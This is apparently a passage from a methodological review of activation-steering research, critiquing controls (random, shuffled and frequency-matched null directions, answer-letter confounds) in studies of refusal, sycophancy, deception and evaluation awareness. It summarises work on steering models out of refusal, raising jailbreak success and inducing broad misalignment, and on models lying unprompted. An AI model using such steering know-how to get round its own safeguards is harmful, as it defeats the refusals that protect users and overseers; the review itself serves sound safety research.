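Raj reached a more favourable conclusion in November 2026, after testing CAA vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each vector, Raj looked for the coefficient that had the largest behavioural effect while keeping losses on three general benchmarks within a fixed limit. This gave 109 different settings. On new questions, the average probability of the intended answer rose by 0.124, while the average change for each kind of null direction was close to zero.

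Each setting had 20 null directions of each kind. The table combines Raj's results for the four models.

| Null directions | Their average gain | Settings where the real vector beat their 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Random, equal length | 0.001 | 96% |
| Random, equal KL divergence | 0.003 | 84% |
| Shuffled labels, equal length | 0.001 | 72% |

The averages near zero don't show that individual shuffled vectors are inert, because a shuffled vector is equally likely to point towards the behaviour or away from it. If half the draws raise a score by 4 and half lower it by 4, their average is zero, although each has a strong effect. The averages are therefore consistent with SteerCheck, where shuffled vectors often worked almost as well as the real one.

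The last column is more informative, and it agrees with SteerCheck. Shuffled vectors were the hardest to beat overall and in three of the four models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the real vector beat their 97.5th percentile in only 53% of settings. With 20 draws, that percentile lies just below the highest draw. In SteerCheck, each shuffled vector had a 1.25% chance of beating the real one, so the real vector would beat all of a fresh set of 20 with probability

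$$(1 - 0.0125)^{20} \approx 0.78$$

This is close to Raj's 72%, though the agreement is only rough because the two studies used different models, behaviours and ways of matching strength. A vector no better than its shuffled versions would pass Raj's comparison only about 5% to 10% of the time, so most of these vectors have an effect that depends on the labels.

Random vectors seem to behave differently in the two studies. In SteerCheck they had an average effect of 1.12, or 26% of the real vector's. Since a random vector and its opposite are equally likely, an effect that reversed when the vector was reversed would average to zero. Part of the effect must therefore come from the disturbance itself. For example, if the unsteered model tends to agree with the user, anything that makes it less certain will move the score in the non-sycophantic direction.

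Such an effect could also exist in Raj's data without showing up in the average. Raj steered each behaviour both up and down and counted movement in the intended direction as a gain. A disturbance that always raises sycophancy would therefore count as a gain when steering up and a loss when steering down. Reporting the random vectors' results separately for upward and downward steering would reveal the effect.

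### When random directions change behaviour

The clearest example is *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which trained a probe to predict whether the next event in a story would be social, such as a quarrel or a new alliance. The study then used the probe's direction to steer OLMo-3.1-32B while it wrote 100 stories in each condition, and a language model labelled the events. For comparison, the study also steered with one random vector at right angles to the probe's direction. The table shows the change in the share of social events, in percentage points.

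| Steering strength | Towards social events | Away from social events | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | +17.1 | −24.4 | −6.6 |
| 32 | +26.1 | −32.7 | −7.8 |

The random vector lowered the share about a quarter as much as steering away from social events did. A comparison with the unsteered model would therefore overstate the specific effect of steering away from social events and understate that of steering towards them. At the higher strength, the share was 33.9 points higher than with the random vector when steering towards social events, and 24.9 points lower when steering away. A single random vector can't show what is typical, and another might have raised the share.

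Reversing the steering vector is another useful check. If a vector carries a concept, adding and subtracting it should have opposite effects, as they did in OLMo. In a smaller trial with Gemma 4 31B, Jung and colleagues found that steering in either direction lowered the share of social events at higher strengths. At a strength of 8, most of the stories had broken down, and at 16 and 32 none contained a recognisable event. Someone who tested only the negative direction could have mistaken this collapse for successful control.

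A milder version of the same problem appears in Raj's tests with written answers. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 4 for hallucination (made-up facts). The average score was 1.86 without steering and rose to about 2.08 whether Raj steered towards or away from hallucination. The same vectors had worked in both directions on multiple-choice questions.

In SteerCheck, reversing the vector changed the effect from +4.23 to −3.90. That rules out general disturbance as the main explanation, even though the comparison with shuffled vectors failed.

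Limiting the losses a steering vector causes on some benchmarks doesn't prevent it from damaging other abilities. Raj's vectors lowered accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by 10 percentage points on average, even though losses on the three protected benchmarks were limited to 3 points. Some behavioural changes may therefore occur because the model has become less capable.

### Random planes and refusal

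In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) tested refusal by rotating activations instead of adding a vector. They defined a plane using the usual difference of means between harmful and harmless requests and the first principal component of the differences from all layers. They turned the part of each activation in this plane to a chosen angle and left the rest unchanged. As the angle went around the circle, six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters moved from refusing harmful requests to answering them and back.

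When Vu and Nguyen repeated this with a random plane, it had little or no effect on refusal in five of the six models. This suggests that refusal depends on the particular plane, at least in those five.

The control is weaker than it looks, however, because rotating by the same angle in different planes can move the activation by different amounts. In a model with $d$ coordinates, a random plane contains on average only $2/d$ of an activation's squared length. For the 3,584 coordinates of Qwen2.5 7B, that is 0.06% of the squared length, or about 2.4% of the length. Even a half turn would move the activation by only about 5% of its length. A plane built from harmful and harmless requests probably contains much more of the activation, so the same turn would disturb the model more. Random planes matched for KL divergence would be a fairer comparison.

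### The concept or the answer letter

These comparisons all test whether a vector does more than a null direction. A vector can pass all of them and still control something other than the concept. For example, many steering studies measure success with multiple-choice questions that the model answers with a letter, so a vector could succeed just by making the model more likely to output that letter.

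Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* by changing what the answer letters mean. They used NormBank, a collection of situations in which the same behaviour can be taboo, normal or expected. Cooking on a boat, for example, is expected of the chef and taboo for the engineer. They built each vector from the activations just before the answer, using prompts in which A meant taboo, B meant normal and C meant expected.

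Reassigning the answer letters can test whether a steering vector represents a concept or a letter. If A means "taboo" and C means "expected", a vector meant to move answers from "taboo" to "expected" should favour C over A. The same vector can then be tested with A meaning "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal". It should now favour A over B if it represents the concept, but still favour C over A if it represents the letter.

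The table shows how far steering moved the scores in each sense. The values are averages over four models and three pairs of labels, minus the effect of random vectors of equal length.

| Meaning of A, B and C in the test | Movement towards the old letter | Movement towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
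| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The vectors mostly followed the old letters. In the original format, they outperformed random vectors by a wide margin, but both explanations predict that result, so the comparison could not have revealed the problem. The relatively high value of 2.18 in one row doesn't show much control over meaning, because A still means taboo in that row and the two measures partly overlap.

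Each letter had also always appeared in the same row, and the vectors could have been following an option's position, so Gao and colleagues varied the order of the rows and replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. In all four models, the vectors followed the option names more than the rows. The effect carried over from C to Z but weakened, falling from 3.36 to 0.28 in Gemma 2 9B and from 2.66 to 1.55 in Qwen2.5 7B. Across all these variations, the vectors still followed the old names more than the meanings in three models, but followed the meanings more in Qwen.

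### A small part of the vector does the work

Gao and colleagues then located the part of the vector responsible for following the letters. For many prompts, they calculated which small change in the activation would most increase the score of one letter relative to another. A few directions, between 4 and 16 depending on the model, captured at least 90% of these changes. They split each steering vector into the part within those directions and the remainder:

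$$\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{v}_{\text{letters}} + \mathbf{v}_{\text{rest}}$$

The first part contained 15.4% of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3% of its effect on the old letters. The remainder kept 1.0% of the effect, and stretching it to the full vector's length hardly changed that figure.

The letter effect lies in directions chosen for their influence on letters, which is partly a result of the method. It is more surprising that the rest of the vector, which made up most of it, did almost nothing, at least in this task and at this point in the model. If the rest had contained the concept and the letter effect had hidden it, removing the letter part would have revealed an effect on meaning, but none appeared.

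Random vectors within the letter directions had only about 4% of the real vector's effect, so lying within those directions was not enough to reproduce it. But a vector built to raise the right letters, without any contrast between taboo and expected situations, had nearly twice the real vector's effect at the same length. This vector is a useful null direction because it contains no concept by design and directly changes the outcome that the researchers measure.

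When Gao and colleagues built the vector from activations at the end of the situation, before the model had seen any options, its effect on the old letters fell by 98%. Its effect on meaning remained very small, so using earlier activations removed almost all of the confound but did not produce a vector that works.

### When vectors do follow meaning

The problem doesn't affect every steering vector. Steering at layers halfway through the models moved the answers more towards the meaning than towards the old letter, but three quarters of the way through, the letter had the larger effect. Raj's procedure selected layers between about a third and half of the way through three of the four models, so those results should be less vulnerable.

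Depth may also explain why Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of actions labelled bad, ok or good, was an exception. On this dataset, the vectors followed meaning under all five new assignments of letters. Gao and colleagues treat this as a difference between tasks and evaluation settings. But they also steered three of the four models about halfway through for this dataset, rather than three quarters of the way. Repeating the test at the later layers would distinguish between the two explanations.

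The examples used to build a steering vector can also introduce a confound. In NormBank, each label always had the same letter, so the difference of means contained the letter as well as the concept. When Gao and colleagues averaged vectors from all six assignments of letters to labels, the result followed meaning more than letters in three of the four models. In the fourth, Mistral 7B, it still followed letters more, but by a margin about 90% smaller. Balancing the letters removes a confound from the difference of means, as does matching two sets of requests for word frequency. The averaged vector had a smaller effect than the original (1.26 instead of 4.62) in the format used to build the original, so the confounded vector would have looked better in a study that reported only that score.

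Gao and colleagues also tested published CAA vectors for refusal and hallucination in two Llama 2 models. The vectors had 94% to 110% of their original effect after the answer letters A and B were swapped, so they don't depend on a fixed letter.

### From multiple choice to written answers

A vector can pass the letter test without changing what a model writes. Gao and colleagues had three language models score 918 free-form answers on a scale from 0 to 10, and the scores agreed closely with human ratings on a sample. Steering towards hallucination raised the hallucination score by 1.60 points on average, and steering towards sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by 1.11. Steering towards refusal changed the refusal score by −0.13, with a 95% interval from −0.54 to 0.18, even though the same vectors had strongly increased the preference for the refusing option in multiple-choice questions.

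Raj found much the same in four models, one of which Gao and colleagues had also tested. Steering away from refusal lowered that model's average score from 2.62 to 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4, but steering towards refusal also lowered it slightly, to 2.51. Choosing an option that describes a refusal and refusing therefore seem to be different behaviours. Arditi and colleagues' vector does cause refusals in written answers, but they derived it from harmful and harmless requests, not from pairs of multiple-choice answers.

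The wording of the answers can create another confound. In the examples used to build the SteerCheck vector, the non-sycophantic answer always begins with "No" and the sycophantic one with "Yes", so the vector could encode disagreement or just the word "No". Shuffled vectors would keep this component, pointing in either direction. This may be one reason they resemble the real vector so closely.

Luo and colleagues tested whether steering made models disagree with the user, though they didn't test the words directly. For each of 64 facts, they wrote one prompt in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right. A truthfulness vector should favour the correct answer in both. They tried two models and two ways of scoring answers. In all four cases, steering raised the correct answer's score when the user was wrong, but in three it lowered that score when the user was right. Those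 three results look like a general tendency to contradict the user, which a study that tested only mistaken users would have missed.

Human raters then judged written answers to the same prompts. When the user was wrong, steering made DeepSeek-V2-Lite state the correct fact 17 percentage points more often, with no loss when the user was right. In Qwen3-14B, the gain was only 1.6 points and could easily be due to chance, although steering had a large effect on that model's answers to the original forced-choice questions. The raters judged 83% of all the answers correct, so there may have been little room for improvement.

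### Reading a vector through the output vocabulary

If steering works by promoting particular tokens, the vector's relation to the output vocabulary should predict its success. Ignoring normalisation, adding a steering vector $\mathbf{v}$ near the end of the model changes the score of token $i$, whose output vector is $\mathbf{w}_i$, by

$$\Delta\,\text{logit}_i \approx \alpha\,\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{w}_i$$

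Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested this with 24 concepts that each divide examples into two classes, such as two continents. The prompts asked for a fact with a one-word answer, and steering counted as successful if it made the target word more likely. For each layer, Billa applied the model's prediction head to the activations and measured how often the top token was already correct. The highest rate across layers predicted how well a concept could be steered, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. The steering vector's match with the target token was a somewhat weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.84.

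In Gemma 2 2B, the prediction head produced no correct answers in the first 16 of 26 layers, although a small trained network could already recover most of them. Steering on these facts worked only in late layers, not in the middle of the model. Activations can therefore contain information even where steering with a difference of means cannot change the output.

This experiment measures the probability of a single token, so its results are almost inevitably related to the output vocabulary. They show that steering facts works largely by promoting the answer token, but not that the same is true of refusal or deception, which extend over whole responses. In a separate test on Llama 3.2 1B, Billa found that refusal could be steered from the middle layer, unlike the factual concepts in Gemma. A vector added that early can change what later layers compute, so its effect need not come from promoting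 tokens directly.

An incidental observation by Vu and Nguyen also counts against a simple token explanation. When they rotated every activation, Llama 3.2 3B sometimes produced refusal phrases in several other languages, and Qwen2.5 3B did so mainly in Chinese, although the prompts were in English. A push towards the English words "I'm sorry" would not produce refusals in other languages. But much of the surrounding text was incoherent, so this is weak evidence about normal steering. Their main measure of refusal also counted stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", so a push towards those phrases would register as refusal. Classifiers for harmful content gave broadly consistent results.

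Researchers could test safety vectors with the split that Gao and colleagues used for letters. For a deception vector, they could collect the output vectors of words such as "lie", "trick" and "secret", and remove the part of the steering vector that lies along them. If steering then stops working, the vector probably worked by promoting talk about deception. If steering continues to work, the vector must act through later layers or other words. It could still carry a confound unrelated to the chosen deception words, such as role-play.

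### Steering with word frequency alone

The null directions in these studies can't rule out word frequency as the cause of a steering effect. A random vector has almost no word-frequency component. Mixtures of the top principal components may have one, but its size is unknown. Shuffling the labels removes any difference in word frequency between the labeled groups, along with the concept itself.

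A null direction for word frequency should capture frequency but not the concept being tested. To build one, researchers could write several hundred harmless requests in two versions, one with common words and one with rare synonyms, and take the difference between the mean activations. They could then scale this vector to match a refusal vector's KL divergence and compare how many refusals each causes when added and when subtracted. They could also remove the frequency component from the refusal vector and measure how much of its effect remains. When steering late layers, they should count complete refusals rather than measure the probability of an opening word such as "I", because a vector that favours common words could raise that probability without making the model more likely to refuse.

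## Which controls current safety work uses

Ten papers from 2025 and 2026 give an idea of how often safety researchers use the controls described so far. They came from searches for work that builds or uses a safety direction, and were chosen partly for variety in traits, methods and institutions. They are not a random sample, so the counts below may not hold for the whole field.

Three of the papers concern refusal. Zhang and colleagues measured how single words move a model towards refusing, and *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* steers models with a "compliant" persona. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) removed refusals on politically sensitive topics from Chinese models. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) compared lies a model tells on instruction with lies it tells unprompted. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau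 (2026) studied six models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* tries to make models mention a planted hint in their written reasoning.

Two papers concern character. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes Anthropic researchers, looks for the direction that separates a model's default assistant character from other roles. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) applies the method of Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) to 50 behaviours. Its row in the table represents that method, but not every check in the *Persona Vectors* paper.

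The last two papers examine how steering can make a model less safe. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) built vectors that cause broad harmful behaviour. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) tried to remove the unsafe part of ordinary steering vectors.

In the table, "not reported" means the paper mentions no such control in its description of how the direction was built and first tested. An appendix may still contain one. A surface baseline applies only to work that reads something from activations. The untrained-model control applies only to claims about what activations represent, because an untrained model can't write meaningful answers.

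| Paper | Matched contrast text | Surface baseline | Token-frequency matching or regression | Anisotropy baseline, centring or whitening | Random directions | Label-shuffled or disturbance-matched directions | Untrained model | Varied prompts or paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Used | Used | Used | Not reported | Used | Used | Not applicable | Used |
| *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* | Used (persona only) | Not applicable | Not reported | Not reported | Used | Not reported | Not applicable | Used |
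| García-Ferrero and colleagues | Used (subject only) | Not applicable | Not reported | Used | Not reported | Not reported | Not applicable | Used |
| Luikham | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Used | Not reported | Not reported | Used |
| Heidari and colleagues | Used | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Used | Not reported | Not reported | Used |
| *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* | Used (templates only) | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Used (cosines only) | Not reported | Not applicable | Used |
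| Lu and colleagues | Used | Not reported | Not reported | Used | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Used |
| Bas and Novak | Used | Not applicable | Not reported | Not applicable | Not reported | Not reported | Not applicable | Used |
| Cao and colleagues | Used | Not applicable | Used (same prompts) | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not applicable | Used |
| Li and Kasneci | Used | Not applicable | Not reported | Not applicable | Not reported | Not reported | Not applicable | Used |

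All ten papers varied their prompts, and nine matched the contrasting texts at least in part. For example, Lu and colleagues asked the same 240 questions in every role and wrote five system prompts for each. Researchers make these choices anyway when they build a dataset.

Controls that need a second comparison are much rarer. Only one of the five papers that could have used a surface baseline did, although a word-count classifier trains in minutes on an ordinary computer. Only Zhang and colleagues compared their vector with shuffled or disturbance-matched vectors. At equal disturbance, their vector changed refusal by 8.3 percentage points in the intended direction, compared with 2.8 for a vector with shuffled signs and −0.5 for a random one.

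Outside safety research, *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) used much stronger surface baselines. The researchers trained probes to detect what a request requires, such as a web search or a calculation. For comparison, they trained classifiers on word counts, short letter sequences and sentence embeddings, which also capture what words mean. They wrote 220 requests with misleading words, such as a question about a report titled "Current Stock" that already contains the answer. On these requests, the probes beat the best text classifier by 20 to 24 percentage points. A similar margin for a safety probe would be hard to explain by vocabulary.

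### Missing controls that don't matter, and one that does

A missing control matters only if the paper's claim depends on it. Li and Kasneci searched for a direction that could be removed from a steering vector to restore refusals while keeping the vector's intended effect. Attacks on Qwen2.5 7B succeeded 24.5% of the time without steering and 35.0% with it. Removing that direction from the vector lowered the rate to 15.7%. This improvement is real whatever the direction encodes, so the practical claim needs no control for word frequency.

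Li and Kasneci's experiment also tests a conclusion drawn from cosines. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that a steering vector tends to make attacks more successful the more it points away from the refusal direction, and attributes the effect to this alignment. If that is right, removing the refusal direction from the vector should prevent the increase in attack success. When Li and Kasneci removed it, attack success fell only from 35.0% to 33.6% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 12.5% to 10.8% in Llama 3.1 8B, though it fell from 26.8% to 18.8% in Qwen2.5 14B. The cosine may predict which vectors are unsafe, but the refusal direction explains little of the increase in two of the three models.

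Heidari and colleagues claim that all six models represent whether they are being evaluated, and this claim does need a surface baseline. They built their direction from 16 pairs of short prompts, which introduce either a real user or an AI evaluator, so it can't reflect the layout of benchmark questions. They used it to separate 100 real chats from 100 prompts in MASK, a benchmark for honesty. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 in every model, and a control with random probes did not reproduce this result.

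The random probes show that an arbitrary direction would not separate the two sets, but the cue could still be formal wording or rare words, since chats and benchmark prompts come from different sources. In Noël's study, word counts separated a similar pair of sets almost perfectly. "Evaluator" is also a rarer word than "user", so the training pairs themselves differ in word frequency.

In another analysis, Heidari and colleagues used random directions as a control when testing whether the direction's score for a prompt predicts how openly the model mentions being tested. The highest correlation in any model was 0.188, compared with 0.134 for random directions in the same model. In four of the six models, the random directions reached a higher peak correlation than the real one. They therefore conclude that the two measures are only weakly related.

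They also report that the direction barely changes after the first stage of chat training, with cosines of at least 0.998 between later versions of Olmo 3. A direction that contrasts a nurse with a baker might be just as stable. Without that comparison, the stability isn't evidence about evaluation awareness in particular.

### A random control that could hardly fail

A comparison with random directions isn't always informative. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, adding the persona vector at layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B lowered refusals of harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%. Removing everything along that vector at the same layer brought refusals back to 96.8%, while removing a random direction at layer 22 left them at 1.6%. The paper concludes that the persona controls whether late layers express a refusal.

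But removing a vector immediately after adding it mostly cancels the addition. Refusals stayed at 1.9% when the vector was removed at layer 18, before the addition, where removal can't cancel it. The random direction had a cosine below 0.03 with the persona vector, so removing it took away less than 0.1% of the added vector's squared length. Removing the random direction would have left refusals unchanged whatever the persona vector represented.

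Removing the persona vector at layers 22 and 24 restored refusals to 85.9% and 49.8%. These results are more informative because the model had processed the steered activations between steering and removal, although later layers carry much of an added vector forward unchanged. A better control would be to add an unrelated vector that disturbs the model equally and count the refusals. General disturbance is a serious possibility, since 56% of the steered answers were incoherent or only partly harmful, and only 42% fully bypassed refusal.

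Steering with random vectors can have large effects. Luikham steered Llama 3.1 70B away from fabrication and counted how many fabricated answers became honest. The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception converted 96.55% and 86.2% of them, which corresponds to 28 and 25 of 29. Six random directions averaged 35%. Part of that 35% may come from generating the answers again, and a second run without steering would show how much.

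Bas and Novak report no such comparison. In their tests, steering raised hallucination scores by more than 60 points relative to prompting, and they infer that steering can easily bring out failures already latent in the model. But across all behaviours, steering also lowered average coherence from about 88 to 49 out of 100 and relevance from about 80 to 44. A model degraded in this way may hallucinate more whatever the vector encodes. Raj's vectors, for instance, slightly raised hallucination in written answers whether they pointed towards hallucination or away from it.

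### Identical text and cancelled offsets

Cao and colleagues controlled the wording of their examples more tightly than anyone else in the table. They fine-tuned a model on insecure code, ran the original and fine-tuned versions on the same 6,000 prompts, and averaged the differences between their activations to get the vector. Because the prompts were identical, their word frequency can't account for the vector. The fine-tuned model may still predict different next words, and the vector can include that difference.

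Adding the vector to Qwen3.5 27B produced harmful answers in all 16 categories of two safety benchmarks. Vectors from training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also increased harmful answers. This shows that steering can make a model broadly unsafe. Testing whether narrow harmful training causes the effect requires comparison with a null direction, such as a vector from training on secure code. Random vectors would also be a useful control, since Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which random vectors weakened refusal.

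Other controls have less effect than their descriptions suggest. García-Ferrero and colleagues centre the averages for refused and answered prompts on neutral prompts, then subtract the answered average from the refused one. The centring cancels in the subtraction, as it does in any two-sided contrast, so the difference of means is unchanged.

They also weight the difference by the inverse covariance of the answered prompts, which does change the direction. In their larger dataset, these prompts include code, arithmetic and ordinary conversation. Word frequency probably varies a lot among them, so the weighting should shrink any frequency component in the direction. But this variety also adds a difference in topic, because the refused prompts are about politics. Sadeghi and Becker's results also suggest that strong weighting works better for reading than for steering.

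Such corrections can remove useful information along with the confound. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) therefore tests emotion directions before and after removing the main components of 12,810 neutral texts, to check whether removal helps.

Another partial control is to build the vector in different ways. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* compares vectors built from the model's own reasoning, from templates, and by two optimisation methods, one of which never names a particular hint. On one set of questions, all four raised the share of answers in which Gemma-3 12B mentioned the hint by 24 to 28 percentage points. A quirk of one set of examples can't easily explain that agreement, but a disturbance that all four vectors cause could, so random vectors would still be a useful control.

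### The missing test of token frequency

No paper found in searches of arXiv directly tests whether a safety direction depends on token frequency, by rebuilding it from frequency-matched examples or removing a frequency component. Zhang and colleagues come closest, by regressing word movements on frequency, length and number of tokens.

That regression used movements measured on ordinary harmless prompts. The paper also scores the words on harmless prompts that the model tends to refuse. These scores predicted refusal on new prompts much better, with a rank correlation of 0.92 instead of 0.55. The two sets of scores agree only weakly (0.32), and the paper reports no frequency regression for the second set.

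In another, more reassuring analysis, they appended 24 pairs of harm words and neutral words to 96 prompts and tested whether movement along the direction predicts the change in refusal. They derived the directions from other prompts and words. Before computing the correlation, they removed the average effect of each prompt and each word from both quantities. A word's frequency is the same whichever prompt it is appended to, so this step also removes the average effect of frequency. The correlation was still 0.65, so the direction tracks something about how a word and a prompt combine. It may still contain a frequency component, because they matched the word pairs only for length.

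### How to test frequency directly

The test requires a model that refuses requests and whose training text is public. Pythia has public training text but no chat training. Olmo 3 7B would work, since its developers have released the training text and checkpoints from several training stages.

The first step is to count tokens in a sample of the training text. In a billion tokens, a token with a share of one in a million occurs about 1,000 times, so the count has a random error of roughly 3% if the occurrences are independent. *The Direction of Ignorance* counts tokens this way in the Pile and leaves out the rarest 30% of the vocabulary because their frequency estimates are poor. For words that the model splits into several tokens, researchers can count the whole sequence, as *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* does.

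Next, they would build an ordinary difference-of-means direction $\mathbf{v}$, compute each request's score $s(t) = \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x}(t)$ on new requests and fit

$$s(t) = \beta_0 + \beta_c\,c(t) + \beta_q\,q(t) + \beta_r\,r(t) + \beta_n\,n(t) + e(t)$$

Here $c$ and $q$ again stand for harm and average log frequency, $r$ is the log frequency of the rarest word, $n$ is the length and $e$ is the error. The share of the gap between harmful and harmless scores that average frequency accounts for is

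$$\frac{\beta_q\,(\bar{q}_H - \bar{q}_B)}{\bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_B}$$

In the earlier invented example, this share would be 72%. With real requests, a high share would be only a warning sign, because rare words often come with technical topics.

The third step is to control word frequency when building the direction. Researchers would select three datasets of equal size from a large pool of requests. In the first, the harmful requests use rarer words than the harmless ones by some gap $g$. In the second, the harmful and harmless requests match in word frequency. In the third, the harmless requests use rarer words by the same gap. All three datasets should match on length, sentence form and final token.

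Where the pool is too small, researchers can replace words within fixed frequency bands. *FreqBLiMP* does this for nouns, verbs and adjectives and checks the exact form of each word, since "walked" and "walking" differ in frequency. If frequency and harm add up as in the four-part model of an activation, then

$$\mathbf{d}_{\text{rare}} = \mathbf{k} - g\,\mathbf{u}, \qquad \mathbf{d}_{\text{matched}} = \mathbf{k}, \qquad \mathbf{d}_{\text{reversed}} = \mathbf{k} + g\,\mathbf{u}$$

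apart from noise, with $\mathbf{k}$ for harmfulness and $\mathbf{u}$ for log frequency. Half the difference between the first and third directions isolates the frequency part. Their average should equal the matched direction, which tests whether the two parts really add up.

The missing control is a null direction with the same frequency gap but no difference in harm. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) runs a similar control for word categories, replacing each category with random tokens of similar frequency, length and type and then repeating the analysis. For requests, researchers could build the null direction from two groups of harmless requests, one matching the word frequencies of the harmful set and the other matching those of the harmless set. They should draw several hundred such pairs, because the 20 draws used in that study can't give a p-value below 1/21, or about 0.048.

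To compare detection, researchers would write two versions of each new harmful and harmless request, one with common words and one with rare synonyms. The hardest case is telling a harmful request in common words from a harmless one in rare words. In the invented example, the unmatched direction would rank the harmless request as more harmful if the two differed by one log unit in word frequency.

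Many rewrites will change the meaning, as many of those by Zhang and colleagues did, so researchers should check each version and record whether the model refuses it.

For steering, they would scale the vectors to the same KL divergence on neutral prompts and count complete refusals. With 500 prompts per condition and a refusal rate near 20%, the difference in refusal rate between two vectors has a margin of error of about five percentage points, or less if both vectors are tested on the same prompts.

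| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The matched direction is as close to the original as noise allows, and detects and steers equally well | Frequency contributed little, though topic or phrasing may still be confounds |
| The matched direction does worse on the original data but better when harmless requests use rare words | The original direction used rarity as a cue, and the matched one is the better monitor |
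| Detection stays the same, but steering weakens | The frequency component helped to change behaviour, perhaps by making stock refusal words more likely |
| Rare synonyms raise both the score and the refusal rate | The model itself responds to rarity, so the direction reflects its behaviour but "harmfulness" is the wrong name |
| The matched direction does worse on every test | Unclear, since matching may have left only mild or unusual harmful requests |

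Rating the severity of the requests before and after matching would help to interpret the last result.

The computing cost would be small. Adding and subtracting each of five vectors (the three directions, the frequency null and a random vector) on 500 prompts would produce 5,000 answers. The main benchmark in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* required 6,886 answers from models of similar size, all on one graphics processor. As a rough estimate, renting such a processor would cost less than $100, and having a commercial model write and check several thousand requests might cost a similar amount. Counting the tokens would take an ordinary computer some hours. The largest expense would be one or two weeks of a researcher's time, mostly to check by hand that the rewritten requests keep their original meaning.
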